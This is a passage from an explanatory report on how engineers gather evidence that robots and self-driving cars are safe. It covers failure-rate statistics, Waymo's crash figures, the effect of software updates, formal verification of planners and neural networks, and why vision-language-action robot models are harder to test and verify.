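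Computing had become cheaper. If 10,000 computers each simulated a robot at 100 times its real speed, they would complete three billion hours of simulated operation in 125 days. But, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, the doubt is then about whether the simulator and the test oracle are correct, and even three billion hours will not expose a mistake that the simulator shares with the domain model.

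Simulation is much better at rejecting a planner than at approving one. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated drives with the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. Even with perfect information about its surroundings, the planner crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. A crash rate that high is convincing evidence against the planner even if the simulator is somewhat inaccurate.

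### Hundreds of millions of miles

Road vehicles are the best test of these calculations because companies operate them in large numbers and crashes are hard to hide. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the fatal crash rate of human drivers in the United States since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by these rates gives a requirement of 214 to 273 million miles without a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, arrived at about 275 million miles in 2016. That seemed hopeless then, because 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed more than 12 years.

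Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its total at the end of 2025 was 170.7 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At its pace in the first half of 2026, the fleet would cover Kalra and Paddock's distance in less than a year and a half.

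This does not mean that Waymo has demonstrated a lower fatality rate. The 275 million miles are enough only if the cars were in no fatal crash at all, whoever was at fault, and a single one would raise the distance to about 430 million. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. For more frequent outcomes it does have enough. These are its rates per million miles, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

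| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. A gap this wide is still very unlikely to be due to chance. Some narrower comparisons are inconclusive. For example, Waymo had 9 head-on collisions with an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, but the difference is not statistically significant.

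Waymo compiled these figures itself, although it follows methods that it has published in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, offers a more independent comparison. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the crash reports that companies had to send to the federal government from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial contact, which human drivers seldom do, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Smart Cities Dive reports the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles. The data covered about 50 million driverless miles and included no fatal crashes.

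The IIHS study still relies on Waymo for the mileage, and it could not include Waymo's competitors because they publish too little about their own mileage. Results also varied by city. Carrier Management (2026) lists reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, and an increase of 4 percent in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a reduction of 90 percent, but that figure is for injuries and covers a longer period. The choice of benchmark probably also contributes to the difference. Waymo adjusts for the neighbourhoods its cars drive in, which tend to be dense and have higher crash rates, while the IIHS compared the cars with the whole urban area.

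*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than even the latest generation of human-driven cars. These data weaken a reasonable objection from critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The critics say the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so Waymo's lower accident rate may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

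The figures cover the whole service, including the sensors, the braking and the remote staff whom a car can ask for help, so they do not measure how often the planner is wrong. They are good evidence that the service as a whole injures fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets.

### When the test differs from the job

All of this assumes that the software runs under the same conditions in service as in the test. Daniels and Tudor doubt that this is often true. Their example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The 3/*p* bound would then support a failure rate below 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour, and the program would fail the next day. They also object to adding up hours from many copies, since running a million copies for an hour each gives no evidence about the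 second hour.

Defenders of the statistics reply that software always fails in the same way on the same input, but failures look random from outside because nobody knows when such an input will arrive. This is fair as long as the test inputs come from the same mixture as the inputs on the job. The leap-year program's four years of testing did not meet this condition because they contained no leap day.

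The delivery robot could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a hospital tests it for 3,000 hours, mostly at night, the robot may spend only 30 of those hours in busy corridors. The full test supports an overall rate below one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours, but for busy corridors it supports only a rate below one in 10 hours. The test therefore provides very little evidence that the robot is safe to use during the day.

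Waymo's figures have similar gaps. They cover only surface streets because the company has driven limited distances on freeways. None of its cities gets much snow. Another 270 million miles on the same streets would not show how the cars perform on freeways or in snow.

### What an update does to the evidence

The calculations also assume that the software stays the same. Daniels and Tudor insist that any change restarts the count, unless someone can justify still using the earlier data. The reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that a bad repair can make the software worse by any amount. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

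Taken literally, this rules out strong claims about any robot that receives regular updates. A fleet of 100 delivery robots accumulates 72,000 hours in a month. If the supplier releases a new version every month, no version will reach the 300,000 hours needed for 10<sup>−5</sup>. Waymo covers about 17 million miles a month. If it changed its software monthly, a month without a fatal crash would show only that the current version's fatal crash rate was less than 13 to 16 times the human rate.

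Waymo therefore pools the miles from all its releases and says that splitting them would weaken the statistics. Pooling is a sensible way to find out whether the service has reduced injuries so far, but it cannot show that the next release is safe. Waymo relies on a separate assessment before each release for that.

Discarding all the old evidence seems excessive when an update changes one number in a domain model. Conservative Bayesian methods offer a compromise, in which engineers state only the beliefs they can defend and make the least favourable assumption about everything else.

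Suppose the 100 robots have run for 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and the supplier then changes the crossing time from 7 seconds to 20. The engineers are 90 percent sure that the change has made nothing worse. If they are right, the old hours still count. If they are wrong, the calculation assumes a failure rate just above the limit of 10<sup>−5</sup>, which is the least favourable case because a much higher rate would soon cause failures in service. Confidence that the rate is below the limit therefore falls from 95 percent to 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, rather than to zero. With the flat prior for the old version, it returns to 95 percent after about 140,000 more hours without failure. This takes the fleet 59 days, compared with 125 if the old hours were discarded. If the engineers are only 80 percent sure, about 220,000 hours are needed.

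The saving depends on whether the 90 percent is justified. Under a formula from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who knows only that a method has succeeded in all *n* of its attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A supplier would need eight harmless updates in a row to reach 90 percent. It would also need to know that all eight were harmless. To establish that from operation alone, it would have had to run each version for a long time before releasing the next.

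## What formal verification can prove about planners and neural networks

Running a robot for 3/*p* hours gives evidence only about the inputs that occur during that time. Formal verification uses a proof to cover every input in a stated set, including inputs that would occur only once in a thousand years. It is therefore attractive when testing would take too long, as with a delivery robot that would need 34 years of testing.

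Such a proof needs a model of the system, a model of the world and a specification. For the fire door, the model of the system is a robot that sets off as soon as the door opens, but only if it can travel at 0.34 metres per second or more. In the model of the world, the door stays open for 12 seconds, the robot has to travel 4 metres before its rear end clears the threshold, and its speed never drops below 0.34 metres per second on the way. The specification is that the robot clears the threshold before the door starts to close. This takes 11.8 seconds at 0.34 metres per second and less at any higher speed, so the specification holds for every allowed speed, whereas a tester could try only some of them.

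If the robot slows to 0.2 metres per second because a visitor steps in front of it, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) calls the difference between engineers' design-time models and the real world the "reality gap".

### Domain models, search algorithms and code

An engineer can try to verify a planner's domain model, its search algorithm or the program that implements the algorithm. Verifying one of them does not rule out faults in the other two.

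A proof can show that a condition holds in every state a domain model allows. The engineer checks that the condition holds at the start and that no action can break it, so it must hold after any number of actions. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) mentions one general requirement of this sort, that actions cannot lead to an inconsistent state. For example, the delivery robot must never be in two places at once. The crossing action passes because it removes the robot from *a* before putting it at *b*. It fails a stricter condition, that the robot still has a movement available if an action stops halfway. Checking this condition would have exposed the missing recovery from a blocked door, but not the seven seconds, because a model with a wrong duration can still be consistent.

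The A* search algorithm always extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost, which is the cost so far plus a heuristic's estimate of the cost remaining. The best-known result about search algorithms is that A* returns the lowest-cost plan if the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. Planning researchers call such a heuristic admissible. Someone has to prove admissibility for each new heuristic. *LeanPlan* (2026) combines heuristics written by a language model with proofs that they are admissible, in thirteen planning domains.

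A planner with an admissible heuristic can still be slow. The straight-line distance to the laboratory is admissible because no route can be shorter, but a planner that uses it still searches longer than necessary when a door is out of order.

Proofs about search are also hard to scale. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier attempt to verify the planner of an inspection rover that moves on a grid. They could not verify their detailed model for grids larger than 4 by 4. With another method they proved the requirements for grids of any size, but they had to use a more abstract model, which they acknowledge may be less accurate.

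A correct algorithm can still have a faulty implementation. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) describes a planner that translates a planning problem into a logical formula and passes it to a general-purpose solver. Its developers verified it with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. A small kernel checks every proof step, so a bug elsewhere in Isabelle can make a proof fail but cannot make a false one pass. Isabelle can also generate executable code from the verified definitions.

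Formal verification takes a lot of work. According to *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025), Abdulaziz and Kurz's planner required 17,500 lines of definitions and proofs. The 2025 project, which deals with actions that take time, such as the door crossing, required 43,000 lines, 23,000 of them handwritten.

In 2020, Hill and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fully verified a mainstream planner, because developers often put efficiency first, which makes the code harder to verify. This still seems to be true. Several verified planners now exist, but they are research programs that their developers wrote with the proof in mind. *LeanPlan* cites one from 2026 that runs A* with h<sup>max</sup>, a simple heuristic that estimates the distance to the goal using only the goal condition that is hardest to achieve. None of these projects claims to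 have verified one of the fast, complicated planners that a robot developer would probably install.

It may be more practical to leave the planner unverified and require evidence for each answer. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025), A* logs a proof as it searches, and a separate program checks the proof to confirm that the plan is optimal. The checker relies only on its proof rules, so a bug in the planner cannot make it accept a false claim. Similarly, in the 2025 work on unsolvability, the system reports that no plan exists only if a verified checker accepts the certificate. In the hospital, a false report that no plan exists would leave blood samples waiting on the ward.

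For ordinary plans, *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) provides a verified program that checks whether a plan obeys the timing rules of PDDL2.1. All these guarantees assume that the domain model is correct, so the plan with the seven-second crossing would still pass.

### Bounding the output of a neural network

A learned policy has no domain model to check, but it is a mathematical function whose weights are all available. An engineer can try to prove that every input in a set *X* produces an output in a safe set *S*. For a small network that chooses the delivery robot's speed, *X* might contain all laser readings with an obstacle less than half a metre ahead, and *S* might contain only the speed zero. A verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in *X* with an output outside *S*) or runs out of time.

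Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A tiny network shows the difficulty:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*), with *x* between 0 and 1

The output is always 0. Suppose a verifier has to prove that *y* stays below 0.6. The simplest method calculates a range for each step separately. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so this method puts their difference in [−1, 1]. That range contains the true answer but is too wide to prove the property, because the method does not track that both terms depend on the same *x*.

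Keeping track of the formula is enough in this case, because *x* is never negative, so ReLU(*x*) is *x* and the output is *x* − *x* = 0. If *x* can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the units are undecided, because they pass on some inputs and block others. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. The output is *x* − *x* = 0 when *x* ≥ 0, and 0 − 0 = 0 when *x* < 0. These cases cover every input, so the output is always 0.

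Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so *n* units may require 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases. Ten units could require 1,024 cases, and 300 units could require about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

Good verifiers avoid most of these cases by enclosing each undecided unit between two straight lines. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is never above (*x* + 1)/2 and never below *x*/2. Subtracting the lower line from the upper shows that *y* is at most 1/2. This proves that *y* stays below 0.6 without any splitting, but the verifier would still have to split to prove that it stays below 0.1. In branch and bound, the verifier calculates bounds, stops if they are tight enough, and otherwise splits the problem and repeats this for each part.

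No technique can verify every neural network quickly unless it can also quickly decide whether any given logical formula can be made true, which is a famously hard problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that turns such formulas into networks. Each input represents a variable that is either true (1) or false (0). One output reaches 1 only if the formula is true, and another rules out inputs between 0 and 1. To decide whether the network can produce this combination of outputs, a verifier must decide whether any choice of values makes the formula true. No known method does this quickly for all formulas.

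### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a verifier called Reluplex and tried it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Their study became the standard example in the field. ACAS Xu consists of 45 small networks, each with 300 units in six layers. Each network uses five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft to score five turn advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ten properties tested in the study is, roughly, that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

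According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each check was limited to 116 seconds, and three verifiers completed all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many proofs.

The competition had 13 entrants and 3,373 checks in its main track. These are some of the results for the winner:

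| Network's task | Parameters | Time limit per check | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying small images (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
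| Classifying small images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Recognising indoor objects from a robot's camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 3.5 min on average | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying large images (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 checks, or 94 percent. The 1,080 it solved on the tiny sentence classifiers inflate that share, which is 91 percent without them. Neither percentage can be used to estimate how many networks in general are verifiable, because the entrants voted on which tests to include in the main track.

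The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The verifier solved every check on the largest network, VGGNet16, but fewer than two thirds of those on the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGGNet16 checks allowed only a single pixel to vary, and a small set of inputs leaves fewer units undecided. The transformers also contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. ReluSplitter, one of the competition's test generators, makes a network harder to verify by adding undecided units without changing the function the network computes.

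Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. In another test set, a network that tolerated changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value classified 84 percent of images correctly, and a verifier could confirm the tolerance for 66 percent of images. For a network with a tolerance of 8/255, these figures were 57 and 35 percent.

Robot policies are much larger. OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model released in 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGGNet16 and 90,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. The transformers are the better comparison because OpenVLA also uses transformers. The test's designers kept theirs shallow and narrow so that verifiers might succeed. Progress since 2017 has been fast, so larger networks will probably become verifiable, but nothing in these results suggests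 that anyone could soon verify a complete robot policy of this size for a useful range of camera images.

Verifiers have faults too. Eight of the 13 entrants, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 checks on the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. Nobody has produced a counterexample, but the designers of the checks had already removed the images for which they could find one, so a false claim would probably go unnoticed. ACT received ten penalties on other tests. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties in the main track, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every verifier to supply a checkable proof, much as the proof-logging planners do.

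### Pixels, pedestrians and the specification

A verifier, however fast, can only check a property that someone can write as a formula. This is easy to do for ACAS Xu, because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. For a camera, the set *X* might have to contain every image with a pedestrian in it, and nobody can express "this image contains a pedestrian" as a formula over pixel values. Such a formula would itself be a pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) observes that engineers state safety requirements in terms of objects, positions and movements, not pixels.

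Researchers therefore usually verify a substitute called local robustness. They take an image whose content is known and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel value can change by a small amount, such as 1/255 of its range. This is useful because it rules out networks that change their answer for no visible reason. But it covers only images nearly identical to the chosen ones, and a pedestrian who turns around or puts on a coat changes many pixels by much more than that.

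A proof of robustness also concerns consistency more than correctness. The vision transformers in the competition classify only about 60 percent of images correctly. For a misclassified image, the proof would show that the network keeps giving the same wrong answer when the image changes slightly.

The test with the robot's camera comes closer to a physical requirement. It checks whether the network still recognises an object if the camera moves or turns slightly. The movement can be a hundredth of a millimetre, and the turn 0.00025 degrees. At 0.9 metres per second, the delivery robot covers a hundredth of a millimetre in 11 millionths of a second.

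Another approach is to put an image generator in front of the network. One test in the competition uses a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. A second network, trained to imitate the camera, generates each image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The verifier then handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and requirements can refer to positions and headings. Nine of the entrants solved all 60 checks. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and two numbers cannot represent every puddle, shadow and parked vehicle.

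Zheng and colleagues prefer to separate perception from decisions. Perception produces an explicit list of objects, with the position and uncertainty of each, and engineers verify the software that acts on the list. For the delivery robot, they could prove that it stops whenever the list contains a person within a metre. If perception misses the person, the robot may drive on even though the proof is correct. Engineers must still estimate statistically how often perception misses people, with all the difficulties of the 3/*p* bound.

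### Proofs about a moving robot

A proof about a network is not enough to prove that the robot never hits anything. The controller's output moves the robot, which changes what its sensors measure, and this changes the next output. Engineers have to verify this whole loop, including equations for how the robot moves.

Suppose engineers prove that a delivery robot always stops within half a metre, assuming that it travels at 0.9 metres per second and decelerates at 1 metre per second squared. Under those conditions it needs 0.41 metres to stop. On a freshly mopped floor it may decelerate only half as quickly and need 0.81 metres. (The braking figures are invented.) The robot can then hit someone even though the proof is correct and the controller has no fault.

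The competition also included proofs of this type. One set of 80 checks concerned the stability of a quadrotor controlled by a neural network, and two entrants solved all of them. The designers had trained a second, small network to approximate the real equations of the quadrotor's movement, so a proof of stability applies only to that approximation. To apply it to a real quadrotor, an engineer would also have to bound the approximation's error and account for wind, worn propellers and anything else the equations omit.

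Even the same network can behave slightly differently on a robot than in a proof. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Different computers may also round differently, so an output very close to the limit can be safe on one and unsafe on another.

Closed-loop proofs are still worth doing despite these limits. Tests also rely on assumptions about the world, through the simulator or the choice of corridor, and these are often less explicit. A proof's assumptions are written down, so a run-time monitor can check whether some of them, such as the robot's braking distance, still hold.

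### What proofs of small components achieve

Nobody can verify a whole robot, but a proof about a small component can rule out an entire class of faults, however rare the circumstances that would trigger them. The SPIN study of the Remote Agent found timing errors that its developers would probably not have found by testing. The 2019 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues lists proofs about the control algorithms of surgical robots and the navigation of a ground vehicle. In both cases, engineers can write the movement and the requirement as equations.

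Engineers can also combine such results. Luckcuck and colleagues give each software module in a modular robot a contract that states what the module assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The door's controller might guarantee that the door stays open for 12 seconds after confirming that it is open, and the executive might assume the same. Engineers then use rules of logic to derive properties of the whole system from the contracts. They can verify each module with the method that suits it, such as a proof for the planner and tests for a trained network. Luckcuck and colleagues demonstrate this approach on a rover that inspects a nuclear storage facility.

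The derived property is only as reliable as the weakest of these results, so if one contract rests on tests, the conclusion about the system is not fully proved. The contracts can also be wrong, and the researchers stress that somebody has to validate them against the real requirements. If the door's manufacturer measured the 12 seconds from the opening command and the robot's developer counts them from the confirmation, both modules can satisfy their own contracts and the robot can still get stuck. Writing the contracts down at least gives the manufacturer and the developer a chance to notice the mismatch.

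Automatic proofs can also be easier to repeat when software changes. After an update, a fleet may need months of operation to rebuild its statistical evidence. The full set of ACAS Xu checks takes at most six hours, so a supplier could repeat it overnight for every release. A handwritten proof of 43,000 lines is much harder to keep up to date. This advantage of automatic proofs applies only to small networks with a clear specification.

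The safety gained from a partial proof depends on where the robot's dangerous faults are. A perfect proof of the planning engine could have prevented at most 57 of the 193 defects that Smith and colleagues counted in the Remote Agent's planner.

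## Why recent robots are harder to verify

Smith and colleagues could report separate defect counts for the Remote Agent's planning engine and its interfaces because these were distinct pieces of software. In many recent robots, one large neural network does much of the perception, planning and motion control that separate programs used to do, so testers have fewer intermediate results to check.

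### From a spoken instruction to a movement

The design goes back to RT-2, a model Google announced in July 2023. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Google took a language model that could also process images and trained it to output robot actions directly. In one demonstration, researchers told the robot to move a can of cola to Taylor Swift, and it moved the can towards her photograph, although she had never appeared in its robot training data. Google called RT-2 a vision-language-action model (VLA), and most later robot models follow the same basic design.

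A VLA usually handles one short task at a time, so developers often add a language model to break a long instruction into steps. The language model receives a list of the robot's skills, such as moving to a place or grabbing an object, and turns "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen" into a sequence of these skills (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*).

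Suppose the hospital buys a delivery robot with an arm, and a nurse tells it to take the urgent samples to the lab. The language model might produce four steps: go to the counter, pick up the rack with the red label, go to the laboratory, and put the rack on the bench. For the second step, the VLA receives the step as a sentence, together with images from two or three cameras. It outputs an action chunk, a short run of motor commands. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new images and repeats this until it is holding the rack.

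Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, explain how π0, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, produces a chunk. In training, engineers take a chunk *A*<sup>1</sup> from a human demonstration and some random noise *A*<sup>0</sup>, and mix them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

*A*<sup>τ</sup> = τ*A*<sup>1</sup> + (1 − τ)*A*<sup>0</sup>

The network learns to estimate the direction from the noise to the demonstrated chunk, using the mixture and the camera images. When the robot is operating, the network starts from fresh noise and follows the estimated direction in small steps until it reaches a chunk the robot can carry out.

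The same images can lead to different movements, depending on the noise. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). If the noise is −0.3, the steps lead to −1 and the robot goes left, while noise of +0.3 leads to +1 and the robot goes right.

Several products that a tester could have checked in the older robot are now missing:

| Question | Robot with a planner | Robot with a language model and a VLA |
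|---|---|---|
| What is the goal? | A formal condition, such as "samples at laboratory" | The nurse's sentence |
| Which actions, in which order? | A plan with conditions and durations | A list of sentences without conditions or durations |
| Where is everything? | A map and a list of obstacles | No written product, because the images go straight into the network |
| How should the robot move? | A path, then motor commands | Motor commands only |

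End-to-end driving models turn camera images directly into a path or into steering and braking commands, without first producing a description of the surrounding traffic like the one the planner received in the TeraSim simulations. Some of these models also output a list of objects or a written explanation, but the steering does not necessarily depend on these outputs.

A developer can keep some of these products. The hospital's robot could keep using its map and obstacle list for driving and use the VLA only for its arm. The comparison that keeps the robot from entering a closing fire door would then still work.

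### What each difficulty breaks

Open-ended instructions make it impossible to list every test case. The Remote Agent's testers could describe every planning problem with twenty parameters, but nobody can do this for a robot that accepts any sentence. If the hospital's robot has 20 actions, 200 objects and 50 places, it can be given 200,000 simple instructions, not counting rephrasings. Testing each one 25 times, at one minute per trial, would take a single robot nine and a half years. Open-ended instructions also leave the specification incomplete. Kim and colleagues cite the rule that a soft toy must not go on a hot stove. An engineer can easily write down that rule, but the list of similar rules is endless.

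Recent robot models have too many parameters for the proofs in the previous section. π0.7, which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2026, has a 4-billion-parameter language model and an 860-million-parameter network that generates the robot's movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

Sampled outputs make a passed test less informative. A robot that fails one in 20 attempts at the same task in the same scene has a 60 percent chance of passing ten tests in a row. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each policy 25 attempts at each task, and one policy, π0.5, put a mug on a coaster every time. That result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 11 percent. In a simulator, a tester can reuse the same noise to make a run repeatable, but that tests only one of the movements the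 robot might choose. A proof would have to cover every value of the noise as well as every image.

With frequent retraining, the evidence soon describes an older program, as it does after any update. Retraining can also change which model is best. MolmoAct2 beat four other VLAs in all six of Nguyen and colleagues' task categories when the models were tested without training on the specific tasks. After each model was trained on the same 100 demonstrations per task, either π0.5 or GR00T N1.7 did better than MolmoAct2 on each of the three robots that allow a comparison. A hospital that chose a model by its results without task-specific training, then trained it on local tasks, might therefore have chosen the wrong one.

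Tests and proofs both rely on assumptions about a robot's surroundings that are harder to maintain in homes and hospitals. In a fenced factory cell, engineers can keep the lighting, the camera and the position of every part fixed, and a switch on the gate can stop the robot when somebody enters. A proof can assume these conditions and a test can reproduce them. On a hospital ward, people move the furniture, visitors walk past and somebody eventually bumps into the camera.

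A robot that hands a rack to a nurse or steadies a patient has to touch them, so its specification can't simply forbid contact. Engineers must specify where and how hard the robot may touch a person, yet the same motor command may produce a light touch or a hard push, depending on where the person is standing. Contact is also difficult to test safely. Guo and colleagues left external forces out of their trials on a real arm because the forces could have damaged it, and nobody would test a hard push on a patient. Contact also makes a fallback harder to choose. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching someone.

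### When the scene changes

Researchers have measured some of these effects by changing one condition at a time. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. They changed seven aspects of the tasks and ended up with 10,030 variants. These are the success rates, in percent, of three of the models:

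| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera position or angle | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Objects added or moved | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

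Not all of the changes are modest, although Fei and colleagues describe them that way. The camera could move to twice its original distance, but a hospital could prevent this by bolting the camera to the robot. The change in starting pose is more worrying, because an arm that has just finished one job will seldom start the next from the pose used in the demonstrations.

A further experiment suggests that OpenVLA-OFT handled reworded instructions fairly well because the wording made little difference to what it did. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model did almost as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. The model had apparently learned which movement to make in each scene. A hospital that ran only the rewording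 test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the model follows instructions.

Fei and colleagues also applied two changes at once, with 2,000 trials for each combination. The model did worse than it would have if the effects had been independent. A tester therefore cannot check the lighting and the camera separately and assume the robot will cope when both change.

Guo and colleagues also used LIBERO to test π0 under 17 disturbances. Its success rate fell from 96.0 percent without disturbances to an average of 62.6 percent with them. Irrelevant objects and changed lighting made little difference, but dead pixels in the image reduced the rate to 20.8 percent. Errors in the movements were particularly harmful. Noise of 2.5 percent of the allowed range reduced success to 52.4 percent, and at 5 percent noise the robot failed completely.

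One possible explanation is that the model learns from demonstrations. A small error moves the arm into a position that the demonstrations do not include, where the model's next movement is likely to be worse. In theory, errors can then grow with the square of the task's length, so a task twice as long could accumulate four times the error. A worn motor could have a similar effect, even if the software and the room have not changed.

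When the lighting changed, π0 succeeded in 79.6 percent of Fei and colleagues' tasks but 94.3 percent of Guo and colleagues'. The studies used different tasks and lighting changes, so a claim that a robot is robust to lighting means little unless it specifies how much the light may change.

Guo and colleagues then trained π0 on a real arm, using 25 demonstrations of each of four tasks. The robot always succeeded without disturbances, but with them it picked up a bowl in only 37.5 percent of attempts. That rate rose to 65.0 percent with 100 demonstrations. If a supplier demonstrated the robot to a hospital without disturbances, the hospital would not see these failures.

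Models with similar success rates can also fail in different ways. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, tested three policies in 450 simulated episodes. Two of them had to push a block onto a target. VQ-BeT, which chooses from a fixed set of learned movements, succeeded in 56.5 percent of attempts, and Diffusion Policy, which refines noise into movements much as π0 does, succeeded in 58 percent. But VQ-BeT's movements were 2.7 times as jerky, and it broke a speed limit 2.4 times as often. The third policy, ACT, had to pass a cube between two arms and failed in 19 of 50 attempts. Its failures mostly looked like normal movement, and counting speed violations distinguished them from successes no better than chance.

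A test or monitor that suits one design may therefore miss the failures of another. A speed limit still helps protect people, since a slow arm hits less hard even when it is doing the wrong thing. But the evidence is limited. Gupta used small policies, the largest with 262 million parameters, and did not test OpenVLA or π0. He also describes Diffusion Policy's failures as smooth but stalled, yet the policy was stalled for less than 1 percent of its steps, and stalling did not predict failure.

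### Success rates on real robots

Newer models do much better on some real tasks, but not when the task and place are unfamiliar. From September to October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, at 124 sites such as offices, homes, food courts and factories. Operators made up tasks with whatever objects were there and tried two systems on each, without knowing which systems they were running. In 5,699 comparisons, no system succeeded in more than 13 percent of its attempts in any category of task. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7 percent on tasks the operators rated easy and 0.4 percent on the hardest. Operators may have chosen harder tasks than a hospital would, so these rates do not predict how a delivery robot would perform.

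In the same study, policies did better when the task was fixed. After training on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site, π0.5 succeeded in 84 percent of attempts with a single research-grade arm and 93.6 percent with a pair of arms. GR00T N1.7 reached 82.4 percent on a cheaper arm. But no policy completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid robot.

Developers report similar contrasts:

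- Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, sorted car parts into trays in a pilot project with Mercedes-Benz and succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to Google's figures in kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*.
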